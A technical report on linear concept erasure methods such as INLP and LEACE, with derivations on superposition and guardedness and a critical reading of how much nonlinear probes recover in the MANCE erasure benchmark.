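# What Linear Concept Erasure Leaves Behind: Superposed Features or Nonlinear Structure

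## Linear concept erasure, features and superposition

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods that edit a neural network's internal vectors so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property of the input from them. The network's *representation* of an input, written $x$, is the vector of $d$ activations it computes for that input at a given layer. The chosen property is called the *concept*, written $z$, and might be the gender of the person a biography describes or the part of speech of a word. The edits are affine, meaning that each one multiplies the representation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

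People want such edits for two main reasons. A firm that sorts biographies by profession may want its classifier to ignore gender. A researcher who wants to know how much a language model relies on part of speech can remove it from the model's representations and measure how much worse the model predicts words. The result reflects the model's reliance on part of speech only if the edit removes that concept and little else. Information about other concepts that the edit also removes is called *collateral damage*.

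To find out whether a representation carries a concept, researchers train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts the concept from the representation. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ with a threshold, so its decision boundary is flat. A nonlinear probe (usually a small neural network, sometimes a kernel classifier) can have a curved one. Linear erasure is designed to prevent linear probes from predicting the concept. Nonlinear probes can often still recover a good part of it, and what they can recover is the *leftover information*.

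### Features, superposition and interference

Explaining the leftover requires some picture of what a representation contains. The most widely used one comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A *feature* is a variable that the network represents, and a *linear feature* adds its value times a fixed direction to the representation:

$$x = f_1u_1 + f_2u_2 + \dots + f_nu_n$$

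Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current input, zero if the feature is absent, and $u_i$ is its direction in the $d$-dimensional space. The features themselves are almost certainly complicated nonlinear functions of the input text or image. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, is linear. (What counts as a feature is less settled than the formula suggests: Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and decline to commit themselves to any.)

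The formula allows $n$ to exceed $d$. Storing more linear features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so in superposition some of the $u_i$ must overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading a feature along its direction then also picks up any overlapping features that are nonzero on the same input. This error is called *interference*. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses a nonzero inner product between two feature directions as the mark of interference.

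Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was active on only about a tenth of inputs, the network kept all five and spread their directions evenly around a circle, like the corners of a regular pentagon. The following numbers are derived from that geometry and are not results in the paper. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if feature 1 alone is active with value 1, a readout along feature 2 returns $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ instead of the correct value, 0. A readout along feature 3, two corners away, returns about $-0.81$. A nonlinear readout that ignores everything below 0.31 removes both errors. The scheme works only because features are rarely active together. If features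 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, for example, their sum is a vector of length 0.62 pointing exactly along feature 2, and no readout can distinguish that from feature 2 being active alone with value 0.62.

Even when every feature is linear, a nonlinear decoder can have an advantage. The smallest case has two nonnegative features in one dimension, with $x = f_1 - f_2$. If at most one is active at a time, the positive part of $x$ is $f_1$ and the positive part of $-x$ is $f_2$. A linear decoder can only multiply $x$ by a number and add a constant, so an active $f_2$ changes its output in the same way as a negative amount of $f_1$ would. Shi and colleagues report that, with two features in one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while the unexplained share for a decoder with a rectifier (a function that sets negative numbers to zero)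 approaches zero as the features grow sparser.

The terms "non-linear superposition" and "nonlinear structure" are easy to confuse. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses "non-linear superposition" for superposed features that only a nonlinear decoder can recover, although each feature still enters the representation as a value multiplied by a direction. *Nonlinear structure* is an encoding in which a product, a magnitude, an angle or a curved shape carries the concept, rather than a position along a single direction.

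How much nonlinear structure real networks contain is an open question. Elhage and colleagues expect little, because a network layer is mostly a linear map and can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. They also grant that one can often redescribe a nonlinear encoding as a linear one with more exotic features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) hypothesizes that networks represent base features linearly and derive higher-order properties from them over successive layers. It acknowledges that a concept such as the days of the week, taken as a whole, may not lie along one line.

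### Iterative nullspace projection

The earliest linear erasers removed directions that people had chosen by hand, such as the difference between the word vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the choosing with learning. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, is a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict $z$ from the representations. For a concept with two values, its weights form a single vector $\theta$.
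2. Replace every representation $x$ with $\left(I - \frac{\theta\theta^\top}{\theta^\top\theta}\right)x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This subtracts the component of $x$ along $\theta$ and so projects $x$ onto the *nullspace* of the classifier, the set of vectors to which the weights assign a score of zero. The classifier now gives every input the same output.
3. Train a fresh classifier on the projected representations and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

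The directions found in different rounds are perpendicular to one another, so the rounds combine into a single projection, and each round removes one dimension when the concept has two values. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, a standard set of pre-trained embeddings. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Removing ten directions learned by INLP lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions left it at 80.7%.

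Four points in the plane show why one round of INLP can leave a concept linearly predictable. They come from an appendix to *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), which uses them for another purpose; the INLP calculation is this report's own. The points $(1,2)$ and $(-1,0)$ have $z=+1$, and the points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$ have $z=-1$. Since $z = x_2 - x_1$, the weights $\theta = (-1,1)$ classify them perfectly. Projecting out $\theta$ moves the $+1$ points to $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$, and the $-1$ points to $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(-1.5,-1.5)$. A new linear classifier still gets three of the four right. A second round removes the diagonal on which the points now lie, which erases all the remaining information in the data.

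INLP removed the direction that the classifier used, which is not the direction along which the two classes differ on average. The class means are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so deleting the second coordinate would have made them equal in one step. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) prove in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that this mismatch is general for linear regression, so INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary in that setting. Their method, R-LACE, treats erasure as a game between a projection of fixed rank and the linear predictor that does best against it. It solves a convex relaxation of the game by alternating gradient steps.

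Targeting the class means directly also works in practice. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out the difference between the two class means just once. This gave linear protection comparable to that of 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

### Linear guardedness and equal means

Erasure is always a guarantee against a specified class of predictors, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes it in its discussion of earlier work, so defining it requires choosing that class and a way to score its predictors. The INLP paper used accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier do better than always guessing the majority class. Belrose and colleagues use expected loss instead. Their version, unlike INLP's, has a clean theorem, which explains exactly why a single projection succeeds.

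Suppose the concept has $k$ classes, and class $i$ occurs with probability $p_i > 0$. A linear predictor gives each class a score, $\eta(x) = b + Ax$, where $b$ is a constant vector and $A$ is a matrix. A loss $L(\eta, z)$ is a nonnegative penalty for giving scores $\eta$ when the true class is $z$. It is convex in $\eta$ if the penalty for an average of several score vectors never exceeds the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is convex. *Linear guardedness* means that, for every such convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

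By the theorem, representations are linearly guarded exactly when all classes have the same mean. The mean representation of class $i$ is $\mu_i$, and the mean over all inputs is $\mu$.

*Equal means imply guardedness.* Take any linear predictor and look at its average loss on class $i$. By Jensen's inequality, which is the convexity property applied to averages, that loss is at least the loss at the average score:

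$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(b + Ax,\, i) \mid z = i\right] \;\ge\; L(b + A\mu_i,\, i)$$

If every $\mu_i$ equals $\mu$, the right-hand side becomes $L(b + A\mu, i)$. The score $b + A\mu$ is a constant guess because it does not depend on the input. Averaging over the classes shows that the linear predictor does no better than this guess, and hence no better than the best constant guess.

*Guardedness implies equal means.* It is enough to use cross-entropy. The best constant guess assigns each class its true frequency $p_i$, which corresponds to $A = 0$ and $b_i = \log p_i$. If no linear predictor improves on it, then this point is a minimum over all choices of $A$ and $b$, and the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $A$ must be zero there (the first-order condition). The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score of class $i$ is the predicted probability minus an indicator $\mathbf{1}[z=i]$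 that equals 1 for members of the class and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the condition for row $i$ of $A$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i - \mathbf{1}[z=i])\,x\right] = p_i\mu - p_i\mu_i = 0$$

Dividing by $p_i$ gives $\mu_i = \mu$, for every class.

The covariance between coordinate $j$ of $x$ and membership in class $i$ is $p_i$ times the $j$-th coordinate of $\mu_i - \mu$. The class means are therefore equal exactly when the representation and the label have zero covariance. It follows that an affine edit $x \mapsto Px + b$ achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P$ sends every column of the cross-covariance matrix between $x$ and the label to zero.

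### LEACE

Many matrices $P$ satisfy the condition, including the one that deletes everything. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that satisfies it while moving the representations as little as possible in mean squared distance. The formula of Belrose and colleagues is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

with these symbols:

- $\mathbb{E}[x]$ is the mean representation, and $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the $d \times d$ covariance matrix of the representations.
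- $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the $d \times k$ cross-covariance matrix between representation and label. Each of its columns describes how the coordinates vary with membership in one class.
- $W = (\Sigma_{xx}^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix. The sign $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse wherever one exists.
- $P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{xz}$, that is, onto all combinations of its columns.

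Read from right to left, the formula centres $x$ and whitens it, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions correlate. It then takes the part in the few directions that covary with the label, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it from $x$.

Guardedness requires only that $P$ send certain directions to zero. It leaves open the subspace in which the results land, and a good choice of that subspace preserves more of the data. Earlier work erased with orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but that reasoning treats the subspace as fixed. LEACE needs whitening to choose the subspace well. It projects orthogonally in the whitened space, and once the data return to their original scale the projection is in general *oblique*, meaning that it moves points in a direction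 that is not perpendicular to the subspace.

For a concept with two values the slant is easy to see. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class means and let $\Sigma_{xx}$ be invertible. The formula then reduces (a derivation) to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\;\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[x])}{\delta^\top \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\delta}$$

In LEACE, the fraction measures $x$ along $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\delta$, the direction a least-squares classifier would use, and the subtraction is along $\delta$. INLP measures and subtracts along its classifier's direction, and mean projection does both along $\delta$.

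On the four points from before, LEACE subtracts $x_2 - x_1$ from $x_2$. This moves both points with $x_1 = 1$ to $(1,1)$ and both with $x_1 = -1$ to $(-1,-1)$, a mean squared distance of 1. Setting $x_2$ to zero, the best that an orthogonal projection can do, moves the points a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE moves them less because $x_1$, which is independent of the concept, predicts part of $x_2$, and that part can stay.

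For a concept with k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues report that it removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. Because LEACE removes so few dimensions, they can also apply it at every layer of a network in turn.

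### Classes with equal means

The theorem concerns only means. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives the standard counterexample, in which four clusters lie in the four quadrants of a plane and the concept alternates from one quadrant to the next. With equal weight on the corners $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and $z=+1$ where the two coordinates have the same sign and $z=-1$ elsewhere, both class means are $(0,0)$ and the cross-covariance is zero. LEACE therefore returns the data unchanged, although the product $x_1x_2$ equals $z$ at every point. The paper also shows that an ordinary four-class softmax classifier can identify the quadrant, which determines the concept.

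In the same example, a straight line that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four points correctly, even though the data are linearly guarded. A linear predictor trained to minimise cross-entropy will not find that line, because its optimal weights are zero. The theorem defines guardedness by loss rather than accuracy, so guardedness is slightly weaker than "no linear classifier beats the majority guess". A linear probe can therefore score a little above chance after LEACE without contradicting the theorem.

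In the four-corner example, the two coordinates have covariance $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. The *class covariance difference*, which is the covariance matrix of representations with the concept minus that of representations without it, therefore has off-diagonal entries of 2. LEACE has no step that targets such a difference, so *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) adds a separate projection before LEACE to remove the two leading directions of the covariance difference.

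A nonlinear probe can still tell two classes apart when their means and covariances are equal. For example, suppose one class takes the values $-1$ and $+1$ equally often, while the other is 0 three quarters of the time and $-2$ or $+2$ an eighth of the time each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but the absolute value of $x$ separates them without error. An eraser would have to make the classes' entire distributions match to stop every possible probe. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) attempts this with a learned projection, but still runs a LEACE-type projection first because its distribution-matching objective does not by itself guarantee equal means.

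If a nonlinear probe can still predict a concept from a trained network's representations after LEACE, the classes must differ in covariance or in some finer aspect of the shape of their distributions. There are two proposed explanations for this difference.

The first is superposition, where the concept survives in linear features that share the space with many others. After the edit equalises the class means, those features still vary with the concept in ways that a nonlinear probe can detect despite the interference.

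The second is nonlinear structure, where the network encodes part of the concept in a product, magnitude, angle or curved shape. An affine edit can make the class means equal without removing that encoding, so a nonlinear probe can still detect it.

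## How much of a concept nonlinear classifiers recover after linear erasure

In the original INLP experiment, a small nonlinear network could still predict gender correctly for most GloVe vectors after 35 rounds of projection. The result is surprising because datasets of this kind take their labels from the geometry of the vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* describes a three-class GloVe dataset in which a word counts as male-biased, female-biased or neutral according to its projection onto a single gender direction. Evidently the rest of a word vector also carries gender, in a form that a linear classifier cannot use, even after the direction that defines the label is removed.

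That result covers one concept in one set of word vectors. Avitan and colleagues made a much broader measurement with the benchmark they built to evaluate MANCE, their nonlinear eraser.

### The MANCE benchmark

The benchmark has 119 settings. Thirty-nine pair each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a biography, and the safety of a chatbot's answer. The models have 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. The representations come from the layer halfway through each model. The other 80 settings use celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, which the image model CLIP turns into 768-dimensional vectors. These settings cover 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, and each attribute appears twice, with a different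 set of controls each time.

A text setting has 7,200 examples for training, 2,400 for deciding when to stop training the probe, and 2,400 for the final score. An image setting has only 1,200, 300 and 300 for the same purposes. The eraser and the probe learn from the same training examples.

After each erasure, Avitan and colleagues train a new probe, a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, on the edited representations for at most 200 steps. *Leakage* is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, in percentage points. If 53.9% of the biographies belong to the larger gender class and the probe scores 74.3%, leakage is 20.4 points. Sampling error alone moves such a score by about one point on text and nearly three on images (calculated from the test set sizes).

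A separate probe measures damage by predicting a control concept. The control is profession when the eraser targets gender, helpfulness when it targets safety, and answer preference when it targets sycophancy. For an image attribute, the controls are either the five other attributes most correlated with it or the five least correlated. An edit meets the 3-point damage limit if accuracy on the control falls by no more than 3 points, and the 1-, 5- and 10-point limits work the same way.

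LEACE produces a single edit, which may or may not meet a given limit. INLP produces one edit per round, and the benchmark reports the round with the least leakage among those that meet the limit. As the paper describes the procedure, the benchmark uses the same test examples to choose the round and to compute the reported score, which makes iterative methods look slightly better than they are. *Coverage* is the number of settings in which at least one of a method's edits meets the limit, and the average leakage includes only those settings.

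### Leakage on text

The table gives the average leakage that Avitan and colleagues report for four erasers on the 39 text settings. CovMatch is their name for the projection that removes the two leading directions of the class covariance difference. IGBP (iterative gradient-based projection) is a nonlinear method that trains a nonlinear probe, moves the representations towards that probe's decision boundary, and repeats. A setting counts as "at chance" if the probe scores within half a point of the majority guess.

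| Eraser | Leakage, 1-point limit | Settings covered | Leakage, 3-point limit | Settings covered | At chance, 3-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| LEACE with CovMatch | 9.6 | 30 | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |

Adding CovMatch to LEACE roughly halves the leakage at the 3-point limit. It also does some harm, as the combination stays within the stricter limit in 30 settings, compared with 38 for LEACE alone. Avitan and colleagues stop at two directions because removing a third did not reduce leakage further and began to lower accuracy on the controls.

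These averages are signed, so when a probe scores below the majority guess, its negative leakage offsets positive leakage elsewhere. The paper also reports averages of absolute values, which avoid this offsetting and are higher, at 19.0 for LEACE, 15.6 for INLP and 11.5 for IGBP at the 3-point limit. Signs cannot fully explain the gap, because LEACE has no negative results among its text settings and its two averages should therefore agree. Perhaps the two tables come from separate runs of the probe. Their coverage counts also differ, with 36 settings for INLP at the 1-point limit in one table and 38 in the other. For Obliviator, another nonlinear eraser, leakage is zero over 13 covered settings in one table and 4.0 points over all 39 in the other. Differences of a point or two between methods in this benchmark therefore mean little.

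Changes in coverage can also make an average misleading. In absolute terms, INLP's average leakage rises from 15.2 to 16.0 points as the damage limit loosens from 1 to 10 points, even though a looser limit cannot increase the leakage in any given setting. The average rises because three more settings come within the limit, and they leak about 25 points each.

The concepts behave quite differently from one another:

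| Concept | Majority guess | Probe after LEACE | Leakage | Probe after LEACE with CovMatch | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 13.3 | 56.3% | 0.3 |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 20.4 | 68.7% | 14.8 |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 22.2 | 62.5% | 11.5 |

Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as already solved by linear methods. Their results support this for LEACE with CovMatch, and for INLP on most models, but not for LEACE alone. They present gender as the clearest hard case because it correlates strongly with profession, the control. Gender does leak most after CovMatch, although safety leaks slightly more after LEACE alone.

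The averages also hide large differences between models. In Mistral-7B, LEACE leaves 37.0 points on sycophancy, 31.2 on gender and 31.5 on safety, whereas in Gemma-3-12B it leaves 5.7, 0.0 and 7.9. INLP reduces Mistral's sycophancy leakage to 0.3 points but leaves 29.5 on gender and 34.3 on safety, and CovMatch gives similar results (0.0, 27.6 and 30.0). Llama-3.2-3B closely follows Mistral's pattern. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, CovMatch reduces safety leakage from 24.9 points to zero. So even for a single concept, whether the leftover lies in two covariance directions depends on the model.

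### Leakage on image attributes

On images, a nonlinear probe still scores 4 to 7 points above the majority guess on average after LEACE, INLP or IGBP. This is less than on text, mostly because some attributes are so rare that no probe could score far above the majority guess. If an attribute appears in 5% of photographs, always answering "no" is right 95% of the time, and even a perfect probe can exceed that by only 5 points. After LEACE, the probe does no better than the majority guess on baldness, moustaches or pale skin, but still scores 37.3 points above it on "male", 40.0 on wearing lipstick and 30.3 on smiling. The results for "male" and lipstick are similar with CovMatch (37.7 and 38.0) and INLP (36.3 and 39.0).

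The choice of controls affects measured leakage by changing coverage. At the 1-point damage limit, LEACE leaks an average of 6.6 points over 39 attributes with the least-correlated controls, and 3.9 points with the most-correlated controls. The edits are identical in both cases, but the most-correlated controls are stricter and disqualify the edits for 20 attributes, including smiling and lipstick, which lowers the average.

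### Softmax classifiers and log-linear guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues independently found a lot of gender information remaining after erasure, with another model, eraser and probe. In their paper on log-linear guardedness, they used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of biographies, after which their linear classifiers scored no more than 2% above the majority guess. They asked whether a classifier trained on the edited representations for another task, such as predicting profession, would reveal gender through its predictions.

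A log-linear classifier is a linear classifier with a logistic or softmax output. The paper measures how much such classifiers can learn about a concept by subtracting the lowest cross-entropy any of them achieves from the entropy of the concept's labels. Representations are *log-linearly guarded* to within $\varepsilon$ if this difference is below $\varepsilon$. The difference is zero exactly when the class means are equal, since the proof of that theorem needed only cross-entropy.

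If the other task has just two classes, the answer is reassuring. Suppose an adversary sees only whether the classifier answered "surgeon" or "nurse" and must guess gender from that. The best it can do is to repeat the answer, reverse it or ignore it, and each of these is again a linear classifier on the original representation. So the predictions cannot leak more than $\varepsilon$. (The theorem makes the simplifying assumption that every predictor outputs one of two fixed probabilities.)

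The argument fails with more classes, because a softmax classifier picks the largest of several linear scores, and that choice is nonlinear. This lets a four-class classifier identify the quadrant in the four-corner example. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT by training the two stages together to expose gender. Softmax classifiers with only 4 to 8 outputs recovered almost all of the gender information.

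These classifiers were trained to reveal gender. In the two-class experiments, ordinary profession classifiers leaked far less than the ones trained to leak, so the result describes what an adversary could do rather than what a typical application does by accident. As the paper points out, a softmax layer followed by another classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer, and 4 to 8 outputs correspond to 4 to 8 hidden units. The experiment therefore amounts to a nonlinear probe. This explains how a pipeline of linear classifiers can expose a binary concept after linear erasure, without invoking superposition or nonlinear structure at that step. The classes must still differ in the shape of their distributions for the pipeline to work, and that difference needs an explanation.

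### Leakage within each task class

Such a difference can arise when the erased concept is correlated with what the eraser preserves. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) trained a nonlinear adversary on biographies that several earlier nonlinear erasers had processed. In the adversary's embeddings, men and women within each profession still formed distinguishable groups.

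A small example (a derivation) shows how this can come about with nothing but separate linear features. The representation has two coordinates. The first, $y$, is $+1$ for nurses and $-1$ for surgeons, and the second, $z$, is $+1$ for women and $-1$ for men. Both professions are equally common, 80% of nurses are women and 80% of surgeons are men, so the correlation between $y$ and $z$ is 0.6. There is no superposition here, and no nonlinear encoding either. Applying the LEACE formula gives

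$$r(y, z) = (y - 0.6z,\; 0)$$

Deleting the gender coordinate would not have been enough, because the remaining profession coordinate has a mean of $0.6$ for women and $-0.6$ for men. LEACE cancels that difference by subtracting $0.6z$ from the profession coordinate, which puts gender into it. The four groups end up here:

| Group | Share of people | Position after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 10% | −1.6 |
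| Male surgeons | 40% | −0.4 |
| Female nurses | 40% | 0.4 |
| Male nurses | 10% | 1.6 |

Women and men both average zero, as linear guardedness requires, but a nonlinear probe with thresholds at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ identifies gender without error. Within either profession a single threshold is enough, so a *linear* probe succeeds when the profession is known. CovMatch cannot help, because the two distributions are mirror images with the same variance, 0.64, and differ in skewness. INLP, by contrast, removes $z$ in its first round. Profession still predicts gender, so the second round removes $y$, and nothing remains of either.

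This result doesn't depend on the chosen numbers. If two professions correlate with gender, no edit can give women and men the same average position both overall and within each profession while keeping the two professions' averages different. If women and men had the same average within each profession, each gender's overall average would be a mixture of the two profession averages, weighted towards nurses for women and towards surgeons for men. Because the weights differ, the mixtures are equal only if the profession averages are equal.

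Preserving a correlated task also limits how far a gender probe's accuracy can fall. If the profession can still be predicted, guessing the more common gender for each profession is right 80% of the time in the example. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version for equally common classes: if no linear classifier beats the majority guess by more than $\varepsilon$ in accuracy, then the predictions of any two-class linear classifier are nearly independent of the concept, and the gap between the groups, summed over both predictions, is at most $4\varepsilon$. In the example, the best linear classifier beats the majority guess by 0.3, so the limit is 1.2. The profession classifier reaches it exactly, because it predicts "nurse" for 80% of women and 20% of men, and "surgeon" for 20% and 80%. An eraser that reduced gender prediction to chance would have to damage the profession classifier.

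Erasure can also reduce task accuracy more for some groups than for others. In the example, LEACE moves male surgeons and female nurses close to the boundary between the professions, so with noisy data a profession classifier would misclassify them first. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured accuracy for the group where it was lowest. LEACE lowered this accuracy from 56.5% to 13.7% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds correlate with the kind of bird, and from 78.8% to 59.5% on biographies, but raised it from 39.2% to 50.5% on a set of tweets. A damage limit based on average accuracy, like the one in the MANCE benchmark, could miss losses in a single group.

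### Linear information that the eraser missed

A nonlinear probe can also detect linear information. If an eraser leaves some behind, the probe will pick it up, and the result is easy to mistake for evidence of nonlinear structure.

One way this happens is overfitting. LEACE makes the class means equal on the examples used to fit it, but its estimate of the difference between them contains sampling noise, and on new examples a difference remains. Its size is easy to estimate (a derivation). Scale the space so that each class has variance 1 in every direction, and let $D$ be the distance between the true class means. With $n$ examples split evenly between two classes in $d$ dimensions, the error in the estimated difference has a squared length of about $4d/n$. The squared distance between the class means on new examples is then roughly

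$$D^2 \cdot \frac{4d/n}{D^2 + 4d/n}$$

The image settings have $d = 768$ and $n = 1{,}200$ training examples, so $4d/n = 2.56$. Suppose the classes are Gaussian with $D = 4$, so that a linear classifier gets 97.7% right before erasure. After erasure, the ideal linear classifier would still get 77% of new examples right. With 7,200 training examples, it would get 63%.

A linear probe must be trained on fresh data to detect any of this, because the means are equal on the examples used to fit the eraser. The MANCE benchmark trains its probes and erasers on the same examples, so its results are more likely to miss linear information than to overstate leakage. Training probes on fresh data is the sounder design, but part of the leftover information that then appears nonlinear may be linear. Ravfogel and colleagues found a version of the same problem. Even a two-class classifier trained to predict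 gender recovered a little gender information on held-out data, and they conclude that R-LACE's solution does not generalise perfectly.

INLP can also miss linear information for a different reason. Its usual stopping rule compares accuracy with the majority guess, which works poorly when one class is rare (again a derivation). Suppose 90% of examples come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 10% from one with mean 1 and the same variance. The best threshold classifier predicts the rare class only above 2.7, and its accuracy is 90.13%, against 90% for the majority guess. That is about three more correct predictions on 2,400 test examples, so INLP would probably stop, although the class means are a full standard deviation apart. If the classes were equally common, the same separation would allow 69% accuracy, against 50% for the majority guess.

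Early stopping probably explains little of INLP's 14 to 16 points on text, because the majority class makes up only 51% to 57% of examples in all but one of the text settings. Many image attributes are rarer, but for those the benchmark's measure of leakage has the same flaw as the stopping rule. Pont and Garth avoid this flaw by measuring linear leakage on a scale adjusted for class balance.

### Probes that miss what is there

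A probe can also fail to learn, which makes a concept look erased when it is not. Two results in the benchmark suggest this happened.

For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe scores 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the majority share, and 60.6% after LEACE with CovMatch. CovMatch only removes more directions, so its output contains no information that LEACE's output lacks. A network of the same size could reach 60.6% on the LEACE output by building the extra projection into its first layer. The 6.7-point difference is far larger than sampling error, so the probe evidently failed to train on the LEACE output, and one of LEACE's five "at chance" results is false. The result was also doubtful because profession predicts gender, and accuracy on profession rose by 3.5 points after the same edit.

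The other case is sycophancy in Mistral-7B, where leakage falls from 37.0 points after LEACE to 0.0 after LEACE with CovMatch. Avitan and colleagues also tested AmbCE++, a variant of their method that starts with the same two steps and then moves each representation along the gradient of a nonlinear probe, with no constraint on direction. At the 1-point damage limit, leakage after AmbCE++ is 36.9 points. Processing a representation without its label cannot restore lost information about that label. So if AmbCE++ starts from the same edited representations, as the paper describes, they still contained information about sycophancy that the small probe missed. Gemma-2-9B shows the same pattern, with leakage of 0.0 points after LEACE with CovMatch and 22.1 after AmbCE++.

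Scale is a likely reason. If AmbCE++ uses the same update formula as MANCE, its step size of 29.31 multiplies the component along the gradient by about $-28$ instead of removing it, which would make a faint signal large enough for a briefly trained network to detect. Whatever the reason, the claim that linear methods solve sycophancy is unreliable. The fall from 18.6 to 8.9 points is also weaker evidence for CovMatch than it seems, since a little under half of it comes from sycophancy.

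The benchmark's probe is not strong. It has 128 hidden units and trains for 200 steps, while the probe that MANCE trains internally during erasure has 512 units and trains for 800 steps. A better probe would recover at least as much of the concept, so the leakage figures are best read as lower bounds, subject to sampling error.

Changing the type of classifier may matter as much as making it larger. Akbari and colleagues point out that erasing a concept in one kernel's feature space protects against linear classifiers in that space, but a nonlinear classifier there can still succeed. It helps to add a check that requires no trained classifier, such as *maximum mean discrepancy*, the distance between the class averages in a kernel's feature space. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses this distance as its training objective. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two classes have identical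 distributions. Estimating it from a finite sample still requires choosing the kernel's width, so a small value does not prove erasure.

### Controls for measuring the leftover

- Fit the eraser on one set of examples, train the probes on a second and score them on a third.
- Train a linear probe alongside the nonlinear one, and attribute to nonlinear recovery only what the second adds.
- Compare losses as well as accuracies, or balance the classes, especially when deciding when to stop INLP.
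- Probe for the concept separately within each task class. If a linear probe succeeds there, correlation with the task may be the whole explanation.
- Work out how well the preserved task alone predicts the concept. A leakage figure below that level means that the probe is too weak or the task has suffered.
- Rescale the edited representations before probing, and try several network sizes and a kernel classifier.
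- Plant a known nonlinear signal, such as the four-corner pattern, in the edited representations and confirm that the probe finds it.
- Report every setting with its coverage and sampling error, and retrain the probe wherever a further projection appears to increase leakage.

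## What interference between superposed features leaves behind

If a concept is a single linear feature, independent of all the others, linear erasure leaves no traces of it among the features that overlap it. This follows from a short derivation. Superposition therefore can't explain the leftover in this case, even though a nonlinear probe can partly filter out the interference that a linear probe picks up when directions overlap.

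Let the representation be a sum of features times directions, $x = f_1u_1 + \dots + f_nu_n$, and let $z$ be 1 when feature 1 is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose that $f_1$ is positive when active, and that it is independent of features 2 to $n$ taken together. Feature 1 is then the only one that covaries with the label:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = \mathrm{Cov}(f_1, z)\,u_1$$

The cross-covariance is parallel to $u_1$. By the theorem in *LEACE*, an affine edit $x \mapsto Px + b$ achieves linear guardedness only if $P$ sends the cross-covariance to zero, so $Pu_1 = 0$. What remains is

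$$Px + b = f_2Pu_2 + f_3Pu_3 + \dots + f_nPu_n + b$$

Feature 1 no longer appears. The remaining features are independent of $z$ by assumption, and so is anything computed from them. Therefore, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict $z$ better than a constant guess.

This result does not depend on the number of features, the number of dimensions or the angles between directions. It holds even if the other features depend on one another and vary in strength. It also holds for any affine eraser that achieves linear guardedness, not only LEACE, because every such eraser must satisfy $Pu_1 = 0$.

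Overlap between feature directions does not preserve information about feature 1 after erasure. Feature 1 contributes only the vector $f_1u_1$, which lies on the line that $P$ collapses to a point. Before erasure, a readout along an overlapping direction $u_2$ picks up interference from feature 1, but the value $f_2$ itself contains no information about $f_1$.

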